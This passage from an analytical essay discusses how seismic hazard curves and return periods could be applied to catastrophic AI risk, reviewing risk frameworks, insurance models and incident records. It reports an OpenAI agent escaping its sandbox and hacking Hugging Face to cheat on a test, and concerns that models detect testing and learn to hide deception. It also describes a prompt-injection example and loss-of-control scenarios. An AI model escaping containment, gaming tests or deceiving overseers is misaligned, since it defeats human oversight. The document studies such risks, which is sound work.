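One candidate method is "PRA for AI", a framework from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) bases the framework on the probabilistic safety analysis used in nuclear power and spaceflight. The framework is a spreadsheet for assessing one AI system at a time. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same.

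Assessors then trace pathways, the causal routes from the AI system to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a system adds outside documents to its own database, and an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system later retrieves it while handling a routine request, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the wrong person. Assessors can also start with a harm, such as a power cut, and work backwards to its possible causes.

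The assessors give each pathway one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. The levels have reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. The assessors also give each pathway a likelihood level, a band of odds for the assessment period. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because a precise probability for an unprecedented event would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The spreadsheet then counts the pathways in each combination of severity and likelihood.

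These counts contain much of the information needed for a hazard curve, but an analyst could not simply add up the likelihoods, because the same disaster may appear under several hazard categories. The categories in PRA for AI overlap on purpose, so that assessors are less likely to miss something, whereas seismologists try to count each possible earthquake only once.

The framework also builds caution into the risk estimate, whereas Cornell's method left the safety margin to the engineer. When members of a PRA for AI team disagree, they examine each other's reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This makes them less likely to underestimate the risk, but a regulator who then adds a safety margin may count the same caution twice.

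### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has moved further towards numerical estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that developers should always combine scenarios with estimates. They need estimates to decide which risks to reduce first, but without scenarios they tend to estimate whatever is easiest to measure. The paper also compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, which all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers can't easily give such guarantees for current AI because they do not fully understand how their systems work.

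*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 10 groups that each make 100 attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause an expected loss of $10 million a year. If AI raised the attempts to 150 per group and the chance of success to 8 percent, the expected loss would be $24 million a year.

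Estimating how much AI changes each quantity is the difficult part. The team used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI systems) and asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed them in a workshop and revised them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this model alone.

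For the other eight models, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When the team combined all the estimates, the increase in losses from AI was much larger with the humans' estimates than with Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

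The AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models. They reduced it in the other two, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because Claude predicted that such tools would slow down skilled attackers, and partly because it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline estimates without AI. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very large values, and leaving these out lowered the average. As at Yucca Mountain, assumptions about the extreme end of a distribution strongly affected the result. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

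Expected loss is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Suppose one kind of attack happens 100 times a year, each costing $10 million, while another happens once in 1,000 years and costs $1 trillion. Both have an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but their hazard curves differ. The annual rate of a single attack costing more than $100 billion is zero for the first kind and 0.001 for the second.

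SaferAI's simulations do not fill this gap. Each run draws one value for every quantity from an expert's range and calculates the average loss they imply. The spread of the results shows epistemic uncertainty about the average, but not the aleatory variability that makes one year worse than another. If the experts were certain about the trillion-dollar attack, every run would give a loss of $1 billion, although no actual year would have that loss. Murray and colleagues mention a second layer of simulation as a possible extension, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. In the report on cyber attacks, they add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which is what a hazard curve shows.

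### Bayesian networks and the 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with another proposal for estimating the risk of cyber attacks. Both use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which variables influence others. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. SaferAI uses these networks to combine the steps of one kind of attack. The other proposal would model the wider system, including defences, to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a preset limit. Crossing the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

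A Bayesian network can show how one weakness makes several others more likely, but it quickly comes to need too many probabilities to estimate easily. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five other yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

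The comparison draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include people who worked on both proposals and on PRA for AI. The comparison found no agreement on which kind of model suits which risk. Most current models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Many models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Nobody can check the models against outcomes, because there have been no AI catastrophes.

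### What a hazard curve would add

None of these methods covers the whole range of severities, as a hazard curve would. PRA for AI has a severity scale, but it produces bands for separate pathways, not a total for each severity level. Panels have estimated the risk at only a few widely spaced levels. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The institute's next threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. Disasters that kill 10,000 people and 10 million people both fall between these two thresholds, though they call for very different precautions.

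The answers also suggest that the two groups of forecasters would draw curves of different shapes. In 2026, superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than experts did, but in 2022 they gave the largest events much lower probabilities than experts did. The panels and dates differ, so this is only a hint. If it is right, which group is more worried about AI depends on the severity of the event.

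Rates per year would show when forecasters expect the danger to be greatest. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the experts' medians for rapid progress imply about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 percent a year for the rest of the century. Their medians for slow progress imply about 0.02 percent a year until the end of 2030, 0.05 percent until 2050 and 0.02 percent after that. These rates are rough, since the median for each date may come from a different person. Still, they show that with slow progress the experts expect the years from 2031 to 2050 to be the most dangerous, which is hard to see from the cumulative figures. SaferAI's models give yearly figures, but for losses rather than for the rate of events above each size.

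A logic tree would also keep disagreements visible, whereas a median hides how far apart the forecasters are. SaferAI's simulations keep the spread of the experts' estimates, and analysts can trace it to particular quantities, such as the number of attackers. However, all the experts fill in the same model, so an expert who thinks attacks work differently can't express that view in it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that the field will need several models built on different assumptions. Analysts could then compare the results to see which assumptions matter most. This resembles a logic tree, except that the participants left open how to combine the models' results.

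## What would a hazard curve for AI contain?

A hazard curve for AI would require a list of pathways from AI systems to large-scale harm. For each pathway, analysts would estimate how often it starts and how severe the harm tends to be. They would also need a common unit of harm. Seismologists can measure every earthquake by how much it shakes the ground, but a cyber attack and an engineered disease have little in common besides consequences such as deaths and financial losses.

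### Translating the seismic calculation

Suppose criminals use an AI system to break into the controls of a power grid. The parts of this pathway roughly match those of the seismic calculation, as follows.

| Seismic calculation | Counterpart for AI | In the power-grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake source | Pathway | AI-assisted attacks on power grids |
| Earthquake | Initiating event | A serious attempt to break in |
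| Path of the shaking to the site | Safeguards and spread | Whether the AI system refuses to help, whether the power company stops the intruders, and how many homes lose power |
| Fragility of the building | Society's defences | How many people die in a blackout of that size, given hospital generators and other backups |

The annual rate of events that cause harm S above a threshold s is then:

λ(S > s) = Σᵢ νᵢ qᵢ ∫ Pᵢ(S > s | z) hᵢ(z) dz

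- νᵢ is the number of initiating events per year on pathway i.
- qᵢ is the chance that an initiating event gets past the safeguards.
- z is how far the event spreads, such as the number of homes without power, and hᵢ(z) describes how likely each extent is.
- Pᵢ(S > s | z) is the chance that an event of that extent causes harm above s.

Seismologists usually estimate only the shaking and leave fragility to engineers. For AI, analysts would have to do both steps before adding the pathways together, because z might be a number of homes on one pathway and a number of infections on another. Seismologists would call the result a risk curve, not a hazard curve. AI researchers also use "hazard" in another sense. Murray and colleagues define it in their glossary as the source of a risk, often a capability of the AI model.

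Analysts also have to decide what counts as one event. They could count 1,000 attempted break-ins a year, of which one in 1,000 succeeds, or one successful break-in a year. Both give the same answer if the rate and the probability come from the same definition. Clusters are harder to handle because the definition can change the result. If one group attacks 50 hospitals in a week and three patients die at each, an analyst could record 50 small events, none of which crosses a threshold of 100 deaths, or one event with 150 deaths, which does.

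### Evidence and judgement at each step

Assessors list the pathways mostly by judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues advise them to look separately for harm from what an AI system does well and harm from what it does badly, since ordinary testing mostly finds the second kind. They expect the larger harms to come from competence, or from competence in one area combined with weakness in another, as when a system plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plans.

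There is more evidence about initiating events, at least for misuse. *Machine State of Mind* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, describes an attacker who used AI tools to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries in early 2026. It also describes JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation that it calls the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish. For loss of control, the nearest events have come from developers' own tests. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped its offline test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face for information that would help it cheat on a test.

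Developers can test safeguards, but a good test result may not mean a low chance of failure. Experts at the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe worried that AI models can recognise when someone is testing them. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, compares this to a problem in refineries. A rarely used valve can jam open without anyone noticing until a fire starts and someone needs to close it. The engineer fears that training AI models to pass tests for deception also trains them to deceive better, which would turn visible failures into hidden ones. If so, q could rise while test results improve.

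Test results also go out of date. *Dark Speculation* cites a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams role-played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. That result is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, so analysts would have to estimate this part of the calculation again for each generation. Ground-motion models need revising too, but the rock they describe changes far more slowly than AI does.

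The weakest evidence is about spread, since AI has nothing like the recordings behind ground-motion models. Laux and colleagues point out that thousands of organisations now rely on a handful of AI models, so one bad update could reach many companies at once. Analysts can only guess how many would be badly hurt. That number may also change abruptly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system near a tipping point, where small random changes can set off a sudden large transition. Under some conditions, the chance of crossing the tipping point closely matches the chance of extreme damage. An analyst who has seen the system only before it crosses that point would have little warning of how bad the damage could be afterwards.

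Society's defences are easier to study, because many of the harms can happen without AI. Blackouts and epidemics have long killed people, and researchers can use records of them even if an AI system causes the next one. But there are no past cases of a permanent loss of human control to study.

### Has anyone published one?

Nobody appears to have published a hazard curve for AI catastrophes. The nearest in form is the model in *Dark Speculation*, which treats losses from AI as insurers often treat other losses. Events arrive at random at a constant rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If ν is the number of events per year and G(z) is the chance that a loss is no larger than z, the annual rate of losses above z is:

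λ(Z > z) = ν [1 − G(z)]

This is a hazard curve, although someone still has to supply ν and G. The choice of G matters a great deal. In the paper's simplest case, losses follow an exponential distribution. With a hypothetical average loss of $100 million, only about one event in 22,000 would cost more than $1 billion. A heavier-tailed distribution with the same average could make such losses hundreds of times more common.

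*Dark Speculation* proposes getting the numbers for the curve by having one team write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The idea comes from an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, spreading radioactive caesium on a light wind from the southwest, and to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the government should do the same for the most severe AI risks. The Atlanta exercise covers only the cost of an attack that is assumed to have happened, but a hazard curve also needs an estimate of how often to expect one.

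Insurers have such curves for natural disasters. Companies like Verisk simulate tens of thousands of years of storms, earthquakes and other disasters, then average the losses to get an expected loss per year. For insured losses worldwide, that figure is $171 billion. Modellers can also use the simulated years to count how often losses exceed any given amount.

For AI, the insurance industry has so far only named the perils. CyberCube (2026) describes *Machine State of Mind* as a framework for evaluating losses from AI. Its six families of events range from copyright disputes to failures in the AI supply chain. The report gives no rates and no loss curve, and Laux hopes it will be a starting point. One obstacle to quantifying losses is that an insurer can scan a company from outside and learn that it uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for.

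The closest thing to published points on a curve comes from the company's existing model of cyber risk. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives the chance that insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that they pay out in claims, ends a year well above plan:

| Rise in the loss ratio above plan | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 25% |
| 20 percentage points | 10% |
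| 30 percentage points | Low single digits |

These figures have the right form because they give a probability for each level of severity. But they cover insured cyber losses from all causes, and cyber insurers could have a terrible year in which nobody dies. A rise of 30 points already occurred across the US industry in 2019, after a spike in ransomware. The model can represent AI indirectly, through a "High" setting that simulates a period when attacks become easier or attackers less inhibited.

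Insurance modellers disagree on whether AI requires new sources in their models or only higher rates and losses for existing ones. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that a team at the broker Guy Carpenter thinks AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modellers, but is likely to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. Laux and colleagues treat the most widely used AI models as single points of failure in their own right. On the first view, analysts would raise ν and stretch the distribution of losses for existing pathways. On the second, they would also add a pathway that could hit most of an insurer's customers at the same time.

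The brokers Aon (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*) and Gallagher Re (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*) have both warned of that possibility, and Gallagher Re adds that such losses are hard to model with existing approaches. Some insurers are pulling back from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) focuses on how this affects the use of AI, but it could also make the risk estimates worse, because insurers that exclude AI losses won't collect claims data on them.

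### Deaths, money or a composite scale

Deaths are the simplest unit for the severity axis. People can count them, at least roughly, without having to put a price on harm, and the scale runs from one to about eight billion. But a curve measured in deaths would leave out an attack that emptied millions of bank accounts and killed nobody.

A monetary measure covers that case, and insurers and regulators already use one. It works less well at the top of the scale, where an event might destroy the economy that gives money its value. Analysts would also have to decide which payments and losses to count. Laux and colleagues list only one example incident with a figure above $1 billion, and few people would call it a catastrophe. It is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose pirated books it had used for training.

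Two American laws provide fixed points on both scales. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which an AI model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 people or $1 billion, but later amendments brought it closer to California's law. An analyst could mark these thresholds on the axis and read the annual rate of exceeding each one from the curve. On a scale of deaths, they are close together near the bottom, about seven powers of ten below the threshold used in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, which is the death of a tenth of humanity.

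If the two amounts in each of these definitions are treated as equivalent, they imply a dollar value per person. A threshold of 50 people or $1 billion values each person at $20 million, and one of 100 people or $1 billion values each at $10 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion, implies $2 billion per death. Probably nobody intended any of these values, but anyone who puts deaths and money on one axis has to choose an exchange rate between them.

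It would be simpler to draw two curves from the same pathways, one for deaths and one for financial losses. A regulator could still use them to bound the rate of events that pass at least one of the two thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that events with more than 50 deaths happen at a rate of 0.01 a year and events costing more than $1 billion at 0.03. The rate of events that do either would be between 0.03, if every event that passes the death threshold also passes the cost threshold, and 0.04, if no event passes both.

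A composite scale avoids setting an exact price by sorting events into levels. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which scores threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on the same scales of impact and likelihood. A hazard curve can still be drawn even though the steps on such a scale are unequal. Cornell's Turkish example used the Mercalli scale, which also sorts shaking into steps by its effects. But different assessors need to put the same event on the same step. This is easier for cracked chimneys than for severe disruption of the global order, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes in its definition of catastrophe.

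### Does loss of control fit on any of them?

A permanent loss of human control over AI fits none of these scales well, including those for deaths and money. A takeover that killed nobody would count as zero on a curve for deaths, even if it meant that people never again decided their own future. If it led to deaths 20 years later, the curve would include them, but it wouldn't show when people could still have prevented them.

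Loss of control could go on the top step of a composite scale, alongside extinction. Putting it there requires a value judgement, on which Carlsmith and Tarsney already differed and which risk analysts have no special authority to make. Loss of control also comes in degrees. The agent that hacked Hugging Face was outside its developer's control for a while, but it would make no sense to put that incident on the same step as a permanent takeover.

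SB 53 deals with the problem by treating loss of control as a cause of harm rather than a level of harm. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user, but the risk counts as catastrophic only if the incident could also cause the deaths, injuries or damage above. That suits a law about incidents, but it leaves out the outcome that many AI safety researchers fear most.

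It is probably better to leave permanent loss of control off the curve and report its rate beside the curve. It can happen only once, so a single rate for each year, like Gan's, describes it well enough. Readers could then decide how bad it would be.

### The record of AI incidents

Seismologists begin with a catalogue of earthquakes. The nearest equivalents for AI are collections such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which Jackson and colleagues consider useful for setting up a risk model and testing it against past events. They also describe serious gaps. Developers may publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. Entries often record an incident but not which tools or capabilities the AI system used. Damage estimates vary widely between sources.

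It is often hard to say how much of an incident AI caused. The attacker who broke into 600 security devices relied on weak passwords, which human criminals have exploited for decades. AI let someone with little skill exploit them on a large scale. An analyst could count the whole attack as an AI event, or only the part that would not have happened otherwise. The second option requires estimating how many such attacks people would carry out without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

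Developers' own disclosures have more detail. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. Analysts would want near misses like these to estimate ν and q, but to calculate a rate they would also need the number of agent runs that produced them. Cases from one company are also weak evidence about the others. The cluster in May and June might reflect worse agents, better monitoring or simply what the company chose to review. Seismologists estimate the magnitude above which an earthquake catalogue is complete, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI incidents.

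SB 53 and the RAISE Act may improve the record, because both require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Even a complete record would be short. None of the 17 example incidents that Laux and colleagues describe has more than one reported death, while California's threshold is more than 50. Suppose AI has caused no incident with more than 100 deaths in the four years since chatbots came into wide use. If the true rate were 0.75 a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 5 percent, so four years without one barely rule out a rate that high. Analysts may be able to fill the gap by extrapolating from smaller incidents if the sizes of AI incidents follow a regular enough pattern.

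### An invented example with three pathways

The numbers in this example are invented. Pathway A starts often but rarely kills many people. Pathway B starts about once in 20 years and is more dangerous. Pathway C has never started, and analysts expect it to start about once in 500 years, but it would usually cause a disaster.

| | Initiating events a year | Chance of more than 100 deaths | Annual rate above 100 deaths | Chance of more than 1 million deaths | Annual rate above 1 million deaths |
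|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway A | 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Pathway B | 0.05 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.0001 |
| Pathway C | 0.002 | 90% | 0.0018 | 50% | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.552 | | 0.0218 | | 0.0011 |

The return period is about 46 years for an event with more than 100 deaths and about 900 years for one with more than 1 million. Pathway C, which has no record, accounts for only 8 percent of the rate at the lower threshold but 91 percent at the higher one.

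Analysts could easily be wrong about C's rate by a factor of ten in either direction. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.02 a year would increase the total rate of events above 100 deaths from 0.020 to 0.038 a year, just under double. The total rate above 1 million deaths would rise from 0.0002 to 0.0101, a factor of about 50. A regulator could reasonably act on the estimate for 100 deaths, but the estimate for 1 million mostly reflects how likely someone thinks C is, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

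If B's chance of killing more than 1 million people were 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, B would contribute as much as C at that level, and the total would nearly double. Experience would not reveal the mistake, because with one initiating event every 20 years, even a 2 percent chance means one such disaster in 1,000 years on average.

The exercise is useful even with numbers this poor. It makes people state which threshold they mean, so someone worried about A and someone worried about C can see that they are looking at different columns. It also shows where money would do the most good. Eliminating A would cut the rate above 100 deaths by almost half and leave the rate above 1 million unchanged, while halving C would do nearly the reverse. Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for building risk models before anyone can fill them in properly, because the work exposes assumptions,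 missing evidence and the steps where a pathway is easiest to block.

Analysts could also draw the curve twice, once without safeguards and once with them. Engineers call the first inherent risk and the second residual risk, and refineries routinely compare the two. An engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI lab that had published anything like an estimate of its residual risk. With two curves, a company would have to show at which levels of harm its safeguards make a difference. For example, filters that stop most amateurs might halve the rate of events that kill more than 100 people but barely change the rate of events that kill more than 1 million.

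Because the rates of different pathways are added together, analysts can include a new pathway without redoing the others, provided that they don't count the same disaster twice. Adding rates is harder to justify when one failure could set off several pathways together. The total also covers only pathways that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet, and its scenario writers are supposed to keep moving events out of the last group. Each time they succeed, the curve goes up even though the actual danger hasn't changed. If analysts publish the pathways separately, readers can at least see whether a rise comes from new evidence about an old pathway or from the addition of a missing one.

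## What does a return period mean when the risk is changing?

A return period describes a risk well only while the annual rate behind it stays roughly constant. That assumption is usually reasonable for shaking at a building site over 50 years, because the processes that drive earthquakes change very slowly. It is doubtful for AI, because the systems, their uses and the safeguards around them can all change within months. If a return period calculated today is 1,000 years, the chance of catastrophe over the next decade is about 1 percent if the rate stays constant, but about 77 percent if the rate grows steadily and doubles every year.

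### From rates to probabilities

To convert a rate into a probability, imagine dividing the period into many short intervals. If shaking exceeds some level λ times a year on average, the expected number of exceedances in t years is λt. Split those years into n equal intervals, each too short for more than one exceedance, and the chance of an exceedance in any one interval is λt/n. If the intervals are independent, the chance that all of them pass quietly is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows. The chance of at least one exceedance is therefore:

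P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Since the return period T is 1/λ, rearranging gives T = −t / ln(1 − P). Building codes often specify a chance of exceedance in 50 years. A 10 percent chance corresponds to a return period of 50/0.1054, or 475 years, and a 2 percent chance to 50/0.0202, or 2,475 years.

Dividing 50 years by the probability gives 500 and 2,500 years, which is close enough for many purposes. This shortcut fails when the probability is large. *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016) gives a 72 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in those 30 years. The shortcut gives one every 42 years, but the full formula gives one every 24 years because it allows for more than one such earthquake in the 30 years.

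The formula requires events to be independent and their rate to be constant. *One hundred years of return period*, a paper on floods and other water hazards, shows that a return period can still be calculated in the usual way without independence, as long as the process does not change over time. But the chance of at least one event in a given period does depend on whether events are independent. Suppose that shaking at a site exceeds some level once a century on average. If the exceedances are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 39 percent. If they always come in pairs, a few days apart, the chance is only 22 percent, because a pair comes just once every 200 years on average. Clustering would likewise lower the chance of at least one AI disaster in a given period if the average rate stayed the same.

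### How people read return periods

Even a correct return period is easy to misread. The hydrologist Richard Vogel says in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that return periods give many people a false sense of security, partly because people mistake an average interval for a fixed one. People can also confuse a 1 percent chance per year with a 1 percent chance per century. GFDRR's *A 100-year flood does not only happen once every 100 years* provides a tool for converting return periods to probabilities and notes that a 100-year flood could happen several years in a row.

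In *Expressing Flood Likelihood*, Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn describe two experiments that tested one way people misread return periods. They gave participants either a return period or a probability, varied how recently a flood had happened, and asked how likely and how worrying another flood was. Participants who saw the return period tended to judge that a flood was "due" if there had not been one lately. Someone told that an AI catastrophe has a return period of 1,000 years might similarly conclude that it is centuries away.

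Stating a probability instead avoids some of this confusion, but it may not change what people do. In *Effects of Acknowledging Uncertainty about Earthquake Risk Estimates*, Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu (2018) surveyed 750 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area about an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. Each resident read that the earthquake had a 20 percent chance of occurring, had a 70 percent chance, or "will occur", within either 10 or 30 years. Over 30 years, the two percentages correspond to return periods of about 134 and 25 years. The stated probability had no significant effect on whether people intended to prepare or supported policies to reduce the damage. It changed their judgement of the risk only slightly, and the direction of the change depended on how the researchers measured that judgement.

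Some residents also read that the experts were uncertain about their estimates. This made the experts seem more honest and open but did not change how high residents judged the risk to be, their intentions to prepare or their support for policies. The study measured intentions, not behaviour, and its participants already lived with earthquakes, so they may have learned little from another number.

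*The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, an essay, uses this study to help explain how people can put their P(doom) at 5 percent and go back to building AI. That reading is plausible, although the essay slightly overstates the result when it says that the stated probability did not change people's judgments of risk. The study is weaker evidence about regulators, because a building code works whether or not residents react to the probability it is based on.

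### If the rate doubles or halves

When the rate changes over time, analysts replace λt in the formula with the expected number of events over the period, which is the integral of the rate. The table shows three invented cases. In each, the rate starts at 0.001 a year (a return period of 1,000 years), and any change is smooth.

| Rate over ten years | Expected events in ten years | Chance of at least one | Rate at the end, per year |
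|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.0014 | 0.14% | 0.000001 |
| Stays constant | 0.01 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Doubles every year | 1.48 | 77% | 1.02 |

If the rate doubles every year, the "1,000-year" event has an even chance of happening within nine years. If it halves every year, the event will probably never happen, so an average interval between events has no meaning. Slow changes matter much less. If the rate grew by 1 percent a year, the chance of the event within ten years would rise from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent.

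In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. If the rate of catastrophe started at 0.001 a year, a return period of 1,000 years, and grew as fast as time horizons, it would pass one a year in about three years. The chance of a catastrophe during those three years would be about 36 percent.

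There is no good reason to assume that it would. Even estimates of how fast AI is progressing depend on what people measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing.

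Risk also depends on more than capability. Suppose better models triple the number of serious attacks, while better safeguards cut each attack's chance of success by two-thirds. The rate of successful attacks would stay the same. In SaferAI's models, AI lowered the expected losses from two of the nine kinds of cyber attack. The rate of another kind of catastrophe might stay near zero until models could carry out one crucial step, then jump. METR's doubling time is a good reason to doubt that the rate is constant, but it isn't enough to predict how the rate will change.

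The pace of change can also vary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other forecasters can't easily judge whether the acceleration will continue.

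### Earthquake rates that change

Seismologists do not always assume a constant rate. Strain on a fault takes time to build up again after a large earthquake releases it, so some forecasts depend on how long ago the fault last broke. The Bay Area forecast of 72 percent and Japan's forecasts for the Nankai Trough are examples.

A hypothetical fault produces an earthquake every 200 years on average. If the rate is constant, the chance of an earthquake in any 30 years is 14 percent. If the intervals between earthquakes instead follow a lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm, the chance depends on when the fault last broke. Over the next 30 years, it is 0.6 percent if the last earthquake was 20 years ago and 27 percent if it was 250 years ago. On such a fault, people who think an earthquake is "due" are partly right. Seismologists still argue about how far to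 trust this reasoning, especially when it leads them to expect the next large earthquake in a "seismic gap", a stretch of fault that has long been quiet.

These forecasts are only a partial precedent for AI. Strain on a fault builds up over centuries by a mechanism seismologists partly understand, and the earthquake rate drops after the fault breaks. Nobody knows of a similar cycle in AI risk. People also create the hazard from AI, so even research can increase it. *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley* notes that studying frontier AI models generally makes them more capable, whereas studying the Hayward Fault doesn't make it stronger.

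Earthquakes caused by injecting fluid underground are a closer match for AI risk. The USGS counted an average of 24 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more in the central and eastern United States from 1973 to 2008, but 1,010 in 2015. Most of the increase came from oil and gas companies pumping wastewater into deep wells. A map based on the long-term average would have badly understated the hazard in Oklahoma, and one based on 2015 would have overstated it a few years later, after regulators restricted injection and low oil prices reduced drilling. In 2016 the USGS began publishing one-year forecasts for these regions, because nobody could predict decades of decisions about injection.

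People can sometimes reduce the hazard from earthquakes caused by injecting fluid underground. At the Rangely oil field in Colorado, between 1969 and 1973, USGS scientists raised and lowered the underground fluid pressure and found that earthquakes increased and decreased with it. But the hazard can persist after injection stops. The US Army stopped injecting waste into a deep well near Denver in early 1966, and the three largest earthquakes there came in 1967. Some AI risks would also persist after a decision to stop. For example, a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work), even if it shuts down its own service.

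Forecasts of AI risk should therefore cover short periods and state what they assume people will do. The Forecasting Research Institute partly does this by giving separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. A forecast could also estimate the risk if companies deploy a model with certain safeguards. That estimate could still be correct even if the companies read it and added more safeguards.

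### Chance and ignorance

An annual rate can also mislead when the real uncertainty is about whether the danger exists at all. Suppose an analyst has 10 percent credence that some kind of AI system causes catastrophes at a rate of 5 percent a year, and 90 percent credence that it never does. These numbers are invented. The average rate is 0.5 percent a year, which sounds like a return period of 200 years. But the analyst's probabilities differ from those for an event that really has a constant rate of 0.5 percent:

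| | 10% credence in a rate of 5% a year | Known rate of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Chance within 100 years | 9.9% | 39% |
| Chance in the next 20 years, after 20 quiet years | 2.5% | 9.5% |

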